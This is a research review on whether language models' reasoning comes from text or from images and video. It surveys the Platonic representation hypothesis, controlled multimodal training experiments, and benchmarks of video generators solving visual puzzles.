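If every kind of data led to the same picture of the world, it wouldn't matter much which kind developers started with. Huh and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2024 with their Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either should recover that world.

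Researchers can't directly compare the raw numbers in two models, so they compare which items each model treats as similar. Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each captioned picture, they listed the ten items each model treated as most similar to it and counted how many were on both lists. If the two lists for a picture of a lighthouse share three items, the score is 0.3. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

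They also offer a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some learning methods make two things similar according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

If dogs and beaches appear together four times as often as chance predicts, a learner can find that ratio in either photographs or written descriptions. The match is exact only if every scene has one description and every description fits one scene. In practice, Huh and colleagues found that text and images gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, and that it resembled the way people see them.

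Both sides of the argument about language can use the idea that all data lead to the same representation. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report that supporters of language-only training take it as a vindication, since one might as well use the most convenient kind of data. They note that the same reasoning would justify training on vision alone. Huh and colleagues conclude, more moderately, that images and text can partly replace each other, with a pixel worth some number of words. That would fit the data-gap claim well, although it might take a huge amount of one kind of data to replace a little of the other.

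Koepke and colleagues think the evidence is much weaker than its popularity suggests. With only 1,024 items, two models can agree because neither has a closer match to choose. Given a picture of a car, both may pick the only other car. With millions of items, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions raised agreement up to a point but didn't close the gap, and the agreement that remained was about broad categories.

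Other critics found problems with the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions. Some popular measures still gave scores well above zero, especially for larger models. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but items still tended to have the same near neighbours in different models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is a little more favourable. It finds that models agree about which items are related across the whole collection, but much less about how far apart the items are.

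Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, don't expect scale to remove the difference. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time, even with several pictures of each concept. A likely reason is that some concepts, such as countries, are hard to photograph. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to teach models abstract reasoning from images, though still photographs are a harsh test of what a model could learn from video.

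LeCun's side also uses the hypothesis. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation. The main condition is that each model learns by matching two separate observations of one scene, such as two captions of the same photograph. A language model instead matches the beginning of a document to its continuation, so it also learns the author's wording and style, which pictures don't contain. In their experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 0.184 for agreement with a vision model, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. Next-token prediction on the same texts needed 42 times as many training samples as the JEPA to reach the same score.

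They call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route to platonic representations", and it does seem inefficient for that purpose. But their small model had help from images, because its training data grouped together texts about the same picture, many of them written by an image captioner. They also used the 1,024-item test that Koepke and colleagues criticise. More importantly, agreement with a vision model is a poor measure of reasoning, since the larger model can write a program or work through a proof, while the small one only turns text into representations.

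*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found much the same thing among language models alone. The models represented problems similarly, but the similarity didn't extend to the computation that led to an answer. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. So even if video taught a model the same categories as text, it might not teach the model how to reason with them.

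## What controlled training experiments show about text and vision

Researchers can find out more about where a model's reasoning came from by training many models that differ in one respect, such as which texts they are trained on or whether they are also trained on pictures. Comparing representations can't reveal where the reasoning came from. If the reasoning in vision-language models comes from text, changing the training text should change how well they reason about pictures. If training on pictures also improves reasoning, models trained on them should do better on problems that contain only words.

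### Which texts help a model reason about pictures

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 experiments at Meta on language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters. In one set, they trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters on text alone, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law, literature, food writing or a general crawl of the web. They then attached the same vision encoder to each model and gave it the same fairly short training with images, using a million captioned images and then 3.5 million examples of questions and instructions. Apart from chance, any difference in the final scores had to come from the text.

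The researchers tested the models on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Some mainly test perception, by asking what a picture contains or what a sign or chart says. Others need more reasoning. These include what the researchers call "knowledge" questions, which are science and mathematics problems with diagrams, and "vision-centric" questions about counting, spatial layout and picture puzzles.

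Models trained on code, mathematics or academic papers were among the best on the vision-centric questions. This is surprising because Han and colleagues, using a language model to sort the texts by content, found descriptions of the visual world in under 4% of the code. Models trained on writing about art and food also did well, so the researchers varied the shares of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) and visual description separately. Visual scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about 75% of the training data. Adding visual description helped at first but soon made little difference. Among the mixtures tested, the best had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, but average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, so the exact proportions don't mean much.

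Perception, by contrast, benefited most from the general web crawl, and no narrower source helped consistently. On a separate test of recognizing what was in a picture, the web-trained model's lead was clearest for small and medium-sized objects, perhaps because varied text mentions many minor things. Perception also depended more on the vision encoder. Han and colleagues tried three encoders, and with all of them more reasoning text improved scores on the reasoning questions, while perception scores changed in different ways. Removing the perception examples from the image training hurt perception badly, but removing the reasoning examples hurt reasoning only modestly, which suggests that much of a model's visual reasoning comes from text and much of its perception from images.

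That is what Rothschild and Levine would expect, but the reasoning was very weak. Han and colleagues asked some models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As code reasoning went from none to 100% of the training text, the share of logically sound explanations rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%.

The largest test was also less tidy than the theory. Han and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One learned from a mixture chosen for language tasks, about 33% of it reasoning text, and the other from a mixture with about 52%. If reasoning text mainly improves reasoning, the second model should have gained most on the knowledge and vision-centric questions. It gained least on them:

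| Type of question | Language mixture (%) | Mixture with more reasoning text (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General perception | 46.92 | 49.59 | 2.67 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 2.14 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 0.67 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 0.28 |

The mixtures also differed in other ways (the second had far less literature), and the second model was better at language in general, which may have helped it on every task. In small models, reasoning still seems to tend to come from text and perception from elsewhere, but no one should rely on this pattern too heavily.

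These experiments don't show which property of text helps, since text includes code and mathematics as well as ordinary prose. The benefit could still come from natural language, because programs contain comments and variable names in English and academic papers are mostly prose. If it comes from discrete symbols in a strict order instead, artificial puzzles could work just as well. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to train a model on formal symbols with all the natural language removed, which Han and colleagues didn't do. They suggest that code helps with pictures because both have a strict structure, with parts that belong to larger wholes. Their models' representations did become more like those of vision models as the share of structured text increased, up to 75%, but they measured this with the kind of nearest-neighbour score that critics of the Platonic representation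 hypothesis distrust.

### Reasoning practice without pictures

Researchers can also take a model that can already process images and train it further on text alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft in *X-Reasoner*, using a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model from the Qwen family. They fine-tuned it on 114,000 written solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and science, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics questions whose answers a program could check.

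The model's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, rose from 38.3% to 42.5%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broadly similar text test, rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. By this rough comparison, about three quarters of the improvement in text carried over to images. The model also got better at diagnosing patients from medical images. The subject of the text mattered, as it did for Han and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on both mathematical and medical questions, while the same training on medical questions helped more with medicine than with mathematics.

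Other groups have found the same kind of transfer. In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (2025), training on just 1,000 written examples of reasoning improved a model's results on four visual tests and slightly worsened them on a fifth. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), Son, Yang and colleagues trained a Google model on Korean questions with written reasoning that switched between Korean and English. The model improved on two Korean tests with pictures, and it improved more on questions that needed reasoning than on those about simple facts.

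The transfer can also fail completely. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) describes models that were trained on tasks in text and then tested on the same tasks as pictures. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was more than 94 percentage points lower with pictures in the worst case. Skills learned through reinforcement learning transferred better, but only partly. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning on written mathematics improved a model's performance on similar visual problems but significantly lowered its scores on image-based questions across a broad range of subjects.

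Reasoning learned from text probably helps with a picture only when the model can already extract the relevant facts from it. The Qwen model that Liu and colleagues started with had seen a great many images, so it had probably learned to read diagrams and needed practice in reasoning. If a model misreads a diagram, better reasoning will still start from the wrong facts. Text training still helped the models that failed on pictures, because they learned the visual version of a task much better once they trained on it. This is good evidence for part of the sufficiency claim, since reasoning did transfer from text to pictures, but the ability to read the pictures had to come from other training.

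### Learning to see without captions

Perception may not need language. The vision encoders in today's vision-language models have mostly learned from pictures with captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the captions were necessary. They trained two families of encoders on the same 2 billion web images. One family used CLIP, a standard method that teaches an encoder to match pictures with captions. The other used DINOv2, which ignores captions and teaches an encoder to give similar representations to different views of the same picture.

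CLIP did better among the smaller encoders but improved little beyond about 3 billion parameters. The encoders trained without captions kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size in the study, and at 5 billion and above they could beat CLIP on average. They took longest to catch up at reading text and charts, where the largest one matched CLIP after 8 billion training examples.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn to see without captions, but it doesn't show that a model can reason without language. Fan and colleagues connected each encoder to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the pair to answer questions about pictures. The language model produced the answers. The encoders' training images also came from a collection of captioned pictures, many of them containing text, and the encoders read charts better when they trained on more pictures containing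 text. LeCun, one of Fan's co-authors, can fairly cite the result as support for his view that vision should learn from visual data, but it doesn't help resolve his larger disagreement with the language-model camp.

### What text and pictures give each other

These experiments all trained the language and vision parts separately. With joint pretraining, researchers can add one kind of data and measure how it affects performance on the other. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), also from Meta, did this with 2.3-billion-parameter models that learned to write, answer questions about images and draw. The researchers kept the visual data at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of web text. As the text increased, performance improved on every group of visual questions, most of all on knowledge questions and on reading text and charts.

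Part of this result was inevitable because the tests use English questions and answers, so a model with little language will do badly however well it understands the picture. Generating images without a prompt is a fairer test because it involves no words, and the researchers found that training on text improved that too. They suggest that a good model of language may capture some structure that the visual world shares.

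Another experiment in the same paper makes that explanation doubtful. The researchers replaced the web text with artificial text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times. This text contained no information about the world, yet it improved the models' image modelling more than real text did. Likewise, a model that also learned to generate plain coloured backgrounds predicted text better than one trained on text alone, while a model that also trained on ordinary photographs did slightly worse. The researchers think that learning two things together helps somewhat in any case, but that difficult data also compete for the model's limited capacity. If so, an improvement in image generation after adding text is weak evidence that the text taught the model about the world. The visual questions may be different, since it's hard to see how repeated letters could help a model with a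 science diagram, but the researchers didn't test them with artificial text.

Adding up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation training barely changed scores on language tests or visual questions. Training on captioning made image generation much better but slightly lowered the language scores. The researchers used these results to design a larger model, with 13.5 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Cutting image generation from 25% of the data to 5%, and replacing it with text, raised the average on visual questions from 41.42% to 43.08% and the language score from 52.86% to 54.31%. These results are some evidence against the idea that models will learn to reason by generating video. However, the experiments mostly used still images, and the researchers think a much larger model might learn to use image generation as an internal simulator.

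Tong and colleagues looked more closely at whether visual data harm language performance. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model given raw video without captions predicted new web text slightly better than the text-only model, while the model given captioned images did worst. This suggests that the harm comes from the captions, which are unlike most other writing, rather than from the pictures. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the models with visual data did a little worse than the text-only model, so the video may have done slight harm.

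That is a weaker result than the data-gap claim would suggest for 520 billion tokens of video, but the video did help in other ways. Tong and colleagues found that adding 80 billion tokens of video to 20 billion tokens of visual questions improved the model's answers more than adding 80 billion more tokens of questions. So did adding text or captioned images. In another test, uncaptioned video helped a model predict what a moving robot's camera would see next more than text or captioned images did. This fits the idea that video teaches how scenes change and text mostly teaches other things. It doesn't show learning without language, because the model received its video frames through SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned pictures.

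### Concepts that a model can draw but not recognise

Photographs and captions contain so many things at once that it's hard to tell which piece of knowledge moved from one task to another. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* therefore uses CLEVR, a program that draws simple scenes of cubes, spheres and similar objects. Because the researchers know exactly what is in every scene, they can remove a single concept without changing anything else. For each of about a million generated scenes, the model had to draw the scene from a description, describe it, and answer questions about it.

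In one run, the researchers removed every yellow object from the drawing exercises but kept yellow in the descriptions and questions. In another, they did the reverse. They compared both runs with a model trained with yellow in every exercise and one trained without it. Then they asked each model to draw yellow things and answer questions about them, and repeated the experiment with other colours and with shapes, sizes, positions and numbers of objects.

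Colours and shapes didn't transfer in either direction. A model that had learned to draw a yellow cube on request was no better at answering questions about yellow than a model never trained on the colour, even though its training had paired the word with the colour many times. More abstract concepts, such as relative position, size and number, transferred mostly one way. Models that had learned them by describing scenes and answering questions could draw them better than models never trained on them, but learning them by drawing hardly helped with questions, apart from a slight gain in counting.

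The models had learned more than these tests showed. The researchers gave them 2,000 steps of further training that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than models new to it, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 points higher. Prior practice answering questions did little to speed up learning to draw. So a model that generates pictures can learn something useful about a subject and still fail every question on it until it has had a little training in how to answer. This is a reason for caution about the finding that learning to draw doesn't help models answer questions. A video generator's poor score on a reasoning test may also underestimate what it could do after some fine-tuning.

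### Replacing the pictures with padding

The cleanest test of what images add to training comes from *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Wu and colleagues kept every word of the training data and replaced each piece of every image with the same meaningless token, called padding. If they had dropped the captioned images entirely, they would have lost the captions too and couldn't have told which loss mattered. They trained pairs of models, one with images and one with padding, at six sizes. The largest used 3 billion parameters for each token. The full training set had 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text.

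They measured the value of the images by how much worse the padding model predicted text:

gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

If the loss is 2.00 with images and 2.16 with padding, for example, the gap is 8%. On text that accompanied pictures, the gap grew from about 3.4% at the lowest compute to 8.1% at the highest. It grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.26, so ten times as much compute made it about 1.8 times as large. Larger models evidently benefited more from the pictures. But a photograph of a dog will obviously help a model predict a caption about a dog, so the result on ordinary text is more interesting. There the gap stayed between −0.10% and 0.13% and averaged almost exactly zero. The two kinds of model also had very similar average scores on 15 tests of general language ability, including mathematics, coding and logic.

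Training on images did help with some spatial problems, even when the problems contained only words. Wu and colleagues gave the models 15 spatial tests, such as following directions, finding a way through a maze described in text, and planning how to stack blocks. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.25% and the padding model 39.87%. The advantage was most consistent in finding objects, navigating and planning, while images helped little on average with geometry or everyday physics. Each result comes from a single training run, and the overall advantage varied a lot with model size. It was 3.6 points for one of the smallest models and only about 1.2 for two larger ones, so some of the 4.4-point difference at the largest size could be luck.

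In the stacking test, the model has to list the moves that build a given tower, and a single illegal move makes the answer wrong. The model trained with images succeeded 27.6% of the time, against 21.0% for the padding model. The padding model more often made legal moves but didn't finish the tower. The image-trained model got closer to a full plan but broke the rules about twice as often, typically by trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. Wu and colleagues think the images may have helped that model keep track of the final arrangement, though they don't claim to have shown how.

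So training on images does help models reason in text, but the benefit is narrow, and model size mattered far more. Among models trained without images, spatial scores rose from 15.1% for the smallest to 39.9% for the largest. Wu and colleagues didn't test how much extra text the padding model would need to catch up, which would be useful to forecasters. If it needed ten times as much, developers who want spatial reasoning would have a strong reason to train on images, whereas if it needed only a little more, images would just be a convenience.

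*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that models trained on images of document pages consistently did better than models trained on plain text from the same documents. The images hold more information, because plain text loses the figures, the layout and some of the equations. But most of what is on a page is writing, so a model that learns to read it is still learning from language. The result weakens the case for training models only on text tokens, but it gives little support to the idea that pictures could replace language.

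### What happens when vision joins late

Most developers add vision after training a language model, so heavy dependence on language might partly result from the order of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested this by training every model on a trillion tokens in total and varying the amount of text used before adding visual data, from none to 800 billion tokens. After that, half of the data was visual. Models that started visual training later did worse on nearly all the visual tests, and the extra text improved language performance only slightly.

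However, the model trained on pictures from the start received 500 billion tokens of visual data, while the one that got them latest received only 100 billion, so a gap between them was to be expected. The two larger models, with 13.5 billion parameters, were given equal amounts of visual data. The one trained on pictures from the start averaged 41.42% on visual questions, against 40.66% for the one that first got them after 60% of its training. The later one was slightly better at reading text and charts. The paper calls early joining a "mechanical necessity", which is far too strong a claim for a difference of less than one point.

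Better evidence comes from measuring activity inside the models. The researchers took language models at different stages of text training, trained each on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data, and measured how much each model used the parts that process images. The more text a model had seen beforehand, the less active these parts were, and the less attention the model paid to the image when it answered. The paper calls this "vision laziness". For example, a model trained on a lot of text about bananas may answer that a pictured banana is yellow without using the image, even if the banana is green. Weak activity could also mean that a model processes images more efficiently, but laziness would help explain why some very capable models make elementary mistakes about pictures.

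The researchers also tried teaching language, image understanding and drawing one after another, in all six possible orders. None did as well on the visual tests as learning all three together, even when the models kept revisiting a little of the earlier material. These models tend to forget earlier stages as they learn later ones, so the experiment is a poor test of whether vision is a good foundation for language. That idea is plausible because children see for months before they talk.

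The model's design also mattered. When text and images shared all of the model's processing, it performed worse on both. When they shared the attention mechanism, which lets tokens draw on one another, but had separate layers for everything else, it performed better on each than if trained on that type of data alone. Both designs used the same data, which consisted of very simple text and images with plain backgrounds. Together with the effects of training order, this suggests that some of language's apparent natural dominance comes from choices developers could change. These results don't show how much developers could reduce that dominance.

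The models' small size is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to the best current systems. Even the 13.5-billion-parameter model used only 1.5 billion parameters per token, and models this small can barely do some of the things that matter most. In the stacking test, for example, no image-trained model using 590 million or fewer parameters per token built a tower of five or more blocks. The next size up did so in fewer than 1% of attempts, and the largest in about 17%. An experiment can measure how much pictures help with long chains of reasoning only if the models are large enough to complete some.

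## How well video models reason, and how much of it is their own

The models in these training experiments were small, and commercial video generators are probably much larger. Outsiders can't choose what a commercial generator learns from, but they can give it a puzzle and check whether its video shows a correct solution.

Wiedemer and colleagues ran the best-known study of this kind, generating 18,384 videos with Google's Veo models. Veo generated each eight-second video from a written instruction and a picture, which became the first frame. The researchers made twelve attempts with Veo 3 at each of 62 tasks and judged the results by eye. For seven tasks they also measured success numerically and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2.

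### Solving a maze frame by frame

Chain-of-frames reasoning, in which each frame moves a marker a little further through a maze, ought to suit visual problems, because the walls stay in view and nothing has to be put into words. Wiedemer and colleagues used a red circle as the marker and scored each attempt with a program that tracked the circle and failed the attempt if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 scored 78% on 5×5 mazes, against 14% for Veo 2, with a maze counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. Allowing ten tries raises the score a great deal, since a model with a one-in-seven chance of solving each maze on a single try would also reach about 78%. Veo 3's average on a single try could be higher than one in seven if some mazes were easy for it and others impossible. But anyone using such a model has to pick out the right attempt, which is simple for a maze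 and much harder for many other problems.

Other Google models had different strengths on the same mazes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that also takes images, beat Veo 3 on small mazes given as text characters but fell behind on 9×9 ones. It generally struggled when given a maze as a picture. Nano Banana, an image generator that drew the whole path at once, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. So working through a visual problem in pictures seems to help, though a still image is sometimes enough.

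Veo 3's results on the other tasks varied widely. It correctly continued a series of growing squares in 83% of attempts, connected dots of matching colours in 25%, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in 8%. Wiedemer and colleagues count any success as a sign that the model has the ability, but a single success in twelve attempts could be luck. On visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations. It tended to turn the object around the wrong axis, and this mistake was consistent, because taking a majority vote over ten attempts made its results worse.

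The wording of the instruction also mattered. When the team tried ten ways of asking Veo 3 to complete a symmetrical pattern, its success rate on random patterns ranged from 4% to 68%. The team reasonably treats its scores as a lower bound on what the model can do. But if wording matters this much, a language model that rewords the instruction could also affect the scores.

### What the prompt rewriter contributes

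Veo's prompt rewriter probably solved the simple Sudokus, which came out right in 67% of attempts. To test whether the rewriter could have solved other tasks too, Wiedemer and colleagues gave some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Given only the picture, Gemini couldn't reliably solve mazes, complete symmetrical patterns or steer a robot to its goal. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have solved the mazes, unless it is better with pictures than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the check covered only these tasks, and the rewriter could still have helped in smaller ways, such as by spelling out the rules.

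For problems in words, the rewriter may do nearly all the reasoning. In *Thinking with Video*, Tong, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems to OpenAI's Sora 2 and asked it to write out the solution on screen and speak the final answer. Its spoken answers were right on 98.9% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 92% of MATH-500, a harder set. It did about as well on new versions with different numbers, so it wasn't repeating memorised answers. The team then read the working in 115 of its solutions, from mathematics and other subjects, in which both the written and the spoken answer were right. Only 14% had completely correct working, and 43% were unreadable or illogical, so the right answers probably didn't come from the working on screen.

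Outsiders couldn't switch off Sora 2's rewriter, so the team ran a similar test on Alibaba's Wan 2.5, which lets users do so. Wan 2.5 wrote the right answer to 78.4% of a sample of GSM8K problems with the rewriter on, and to none of them with it off. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.1% to zero. The conclusion that Sora 2 works the same way is only an inference, but the garbled working makes it convincing.

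Tong, Mou and colleagues gave Sora 2 multiple-choice puzzles that people can judge by eye, such as which point a reflected ray of light will pass through. The answers it marked in the video were right 40.2% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the best of three leading vision-language models from 2025. Its spoken answers were right 28% of the time. On one of these puzzles, the video answers were right in 68% of attempts and the spoken answers in 12%. A majority vote over five attempts raised the accuracy of the video answers to 90% and left the spoken answers at 12%.

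If the rewriter had worked out these answers and passed them on in words, the spoken answers should have been at least as accurate as the drawn ones, as they were in mathematics. The video generator therefore probably did much of this work itself. But the puzzles are narrow, and on ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, Sora 2 got only 1.3% exactly right.

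Another way to separate the rewriter's contribution from the generator's is to give the generator a prompt that already describes the solution. He, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *VGI-Bench*, making the descriptions as explicit as they could. Some models improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited and the videos often still failed to show the complete solution. So a good plan in words isn't enough for many visual puzzles, which limits how much of a model's success a rewriter can explain. Failures are also harder to interpret, because a generator that can't carry out a given plan may be failing at execution instead of reasoning. He, Wei and colleagues add that some solutions are hard to describe precisely in language.

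Researchers could better determine how much of a video model's reasoning is its own if developers gave them control of the prompt rewriter. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) tested six video models but applied its own rewriting method only to the three whose built-in rewriter could be replaced or disabled. All three were from the Wan family, and the excluded models were Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.5.

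### Scores on later tests

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* tested six models on 59 problems in 12 areas, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the videos from 0 to 4. Sora 2 scored highest, at 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45. But each score averages five qualities, including how steady the video looks. Kling's first model, the oldest tested, scored 2.43 for steadiness but 0.01 for following the instruction. No model scored above 0.59 for following the instruction, which is probably the closest of the five qualities to getting the answer right.

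*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), or VBVR for short, describes a much larger effort. More than 50 researchers and engineers wrote programs that generate examples of 150 kinds of puzzle, and they used 100 kinds for testing. Other programs grade the videos by fixed rules. People scored 0.974 out of 1, compared with 0.546 for Sora 2 and 0.480 for Veo 3.1.

The grading gives part marks, so Sora 2's score of 55% doesn't mean it solved 55% of the puzzles. In one puzzle, a dot has to fetch a key from a maze and take it to the door of the same colour. Moving through the maze earns 30% of the marks, collecting the key 35%, reaching the door 25%, and doing things in the right order 10%. A video in which the dot collected the key but never reached a door would still score 65%. The gap between video models and people is therefore probably larger than these scores suggest.

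Newer models have done better, but none is close to reliable. A 2026 study by He and colleagues tested nine video models on 27 tasks, such as untying a knot or solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The researchers mostly used realistic pictures, because video models learn largely from ordinary footage and may fail on line drawings for causes unrelated to reasoning. A video's score is its progress towards the goal multiplied by how well it keeps to the rules, so a video that jumps straight to a finished puzzle gets a low score.

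Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored highest with 51.0 out of 100. MiniMax-H3 came second overall but beat Seedance on rule-governed puzzles, by 50.6 to 44.6. The team accepted a task only if at least one leading model could solve an easy example and at least one couldn't, so middling scores were likely. The test is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what share of visual problems they can solve.

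Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, revised the VBVR puzzles and added 150 new kinds. By their count, 47% of the new kinds need several steps of reasoning, compared with 7% of the old ones. Seedance 2.0 was again the best of the commercial video models:

| Video model | VBVR (out of 1) | VBVR-Pro (out of 1) | VGI-Bench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | – | 0.499 | 51.0 |
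| MiniMax-H3 | – | – | 44.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | – | 0.392 | 44.0 |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 | – | 36.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.309 | 32.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.371 | 0.182 | 21.6 |
| Wan 2.2, fine-tuned on VBVR puzzles | 0.685 | 0.517 | 41.2 |

Apart from the fine-tuned model, the order is the same wherever the tests overlap, which is reassuring because they use different puzzles and grading methods. Xu and colleagues found that vision-language models make poor graders. When six of them graded the same videos again, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, though never by more than about 0.22 out of 1. VGI-Bench uses such a grader, which agreed with people on 73% of comparisons between pairs of videos, so small differences between models on that test mean little.

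### What practice on puzzles adds

Fine-tuning provides better evidence about the generator, because it changes the generator but not any rewriter. The VBVR team fine-tuned Wan 2.2, an open model, on up to 500,000 videos of solved puzzles. The model's overall score rose from 0.371 to 0.685, well above Sora 2's. On 50 kinds of puzzle left out of the training, its score rose from 0.329 to 0.610.

More examples eventually stopped improving the model's performance. On familiar kinds of puzzle, it scored 0.771 after 400,000 examples and 0.760 after 500,000. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* attributes this to "fundamental" limits in the design of current video generators. The explanation may be simpler. The team trained only a small add-on to the model and used the same 100 kinds of puzzle throughout, so the model may have had little left to learn from further examples.

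The later results favour this explanation. Xu and colleagues trained the same model, Wan 2.2, on 250 kinds of puzzle and tried it on tests designed by other groups. On V-ReasonBench, a test of visual puzzles and physics, it scored 10.2 before either training, 18.1 after the VBVR training and 38.2 after the new training. On a small version of the test that Tong, Mou and colleagues had built, its scores were 25.7, 30.7 and 52.9, while Veo 3.1 scored 27.7. The new training set also contained more examples, but the variety probably mattered more, because extra examples of the old puzzles had stopped helping.

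It is less clear that the training produced general reasoning. When He and colleagues sorted their own tasks by how much they resembled the VBVR training puzzles, they found that fine-tuning raised Wan 2.2's score by 40.5 points on tasks with a similar structure, 17.1 on partly similar tasks and only 6.2 on dissimilar tasks. An older model, Wan 2.1, lost 3.6 points on the dissimilar tasks after the same kind of training. On tasks that depend on events happening in the right order, fine-tuning lowered Wan 2.2's score from 37.0 to 25.8.

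This explains why the VBVR team found such a large improvement on unfamiliar puzzles. Those puzzles had the same simple, abstract style as the training puzzles, whereas He and colleagues changed both the style and the kind of task. General reasoning involves solving new kinds of problems, so the 6-point gain is more relevant.

Part of the improvement also had little to do with reasoning. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* reports that Wan 2.2 often altered objects or layouts it should have left alone, and a model can't solve a puzzle that keeps changing. Training taught it to leave them unchanged. In the knot task, for instance, He and colleagues found that the trained model broke far fewer rules but was hardly any better at untying the knot.

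Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has finished pretraining but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or had reinforcement learning. If they are right, reinforcement learning could add a lot. Xu and colleagues tried it on a smaller Wan model that had already trained on their puzzles, and its score rose from 0.470 to 0.548. Further ordinary training on the same examples raised it to only 0.503. On kinds of puzzle the model hadn't trained on, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.300 to 0.377. This gain is encouraging but small compared with what reinforcement learning has done for language models.

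### Where in the process a solution forms

Most video generators don't produce frames in the order in which we watch them, although the phrase "chain of frames" suggests that a model solves a puzzle in that order. *Memento* (2026) explains that each denoising step updates the entire clip at once, and that each frame's update depends on all the others, including later ones. The end of a maze video therefore takes shape at the same time as the beginning.

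*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) examined how videos change during denoising and concluded that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps, which it calls a "chain of steps". When the task is a maze, the video often contains traces of several routes in the early steps. The model then drops most of them, and the solution mainly settles in the middle steps. The paper also reports that models sometimes correct their own mistakes during denoising.

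He and colleagues found very little self-correction in four open video models. They looked at partly finished videos after 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Between any two of these points, fewer than 1% of the videos went from a wrong solution to the right one. Changes from one wrong solution to another were much more common and affected about a quarter of the videos between steps 10 and 20. After step 20, 91% of the solutions, right or wrong, stayed the same.

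Training may affect this. Xu and colleagues describe a puzzle in which a model had to continue a sequence of colours. Before reinforcement learning, the model settled on the wrong colour in the first few steps and kept it. After reinforcement learning, it also started with a wrong colour, but changed it at step 6 and ended with the right one. This single example shows that useful correction can happen, but not how often.

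If solutions form across denoising steps, the finished video may be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. In one VBVR puzzle, the correct procedure is to try pieces one at a time until one fits a gap. The fine-tuned model produced videos that looked like trial and error but didn't reflect how it had chosen the piece. The researchers call this "correct answer, wrong method". Written reasoning from language models can mislead in the same way, but the model does write each step before starting the next.

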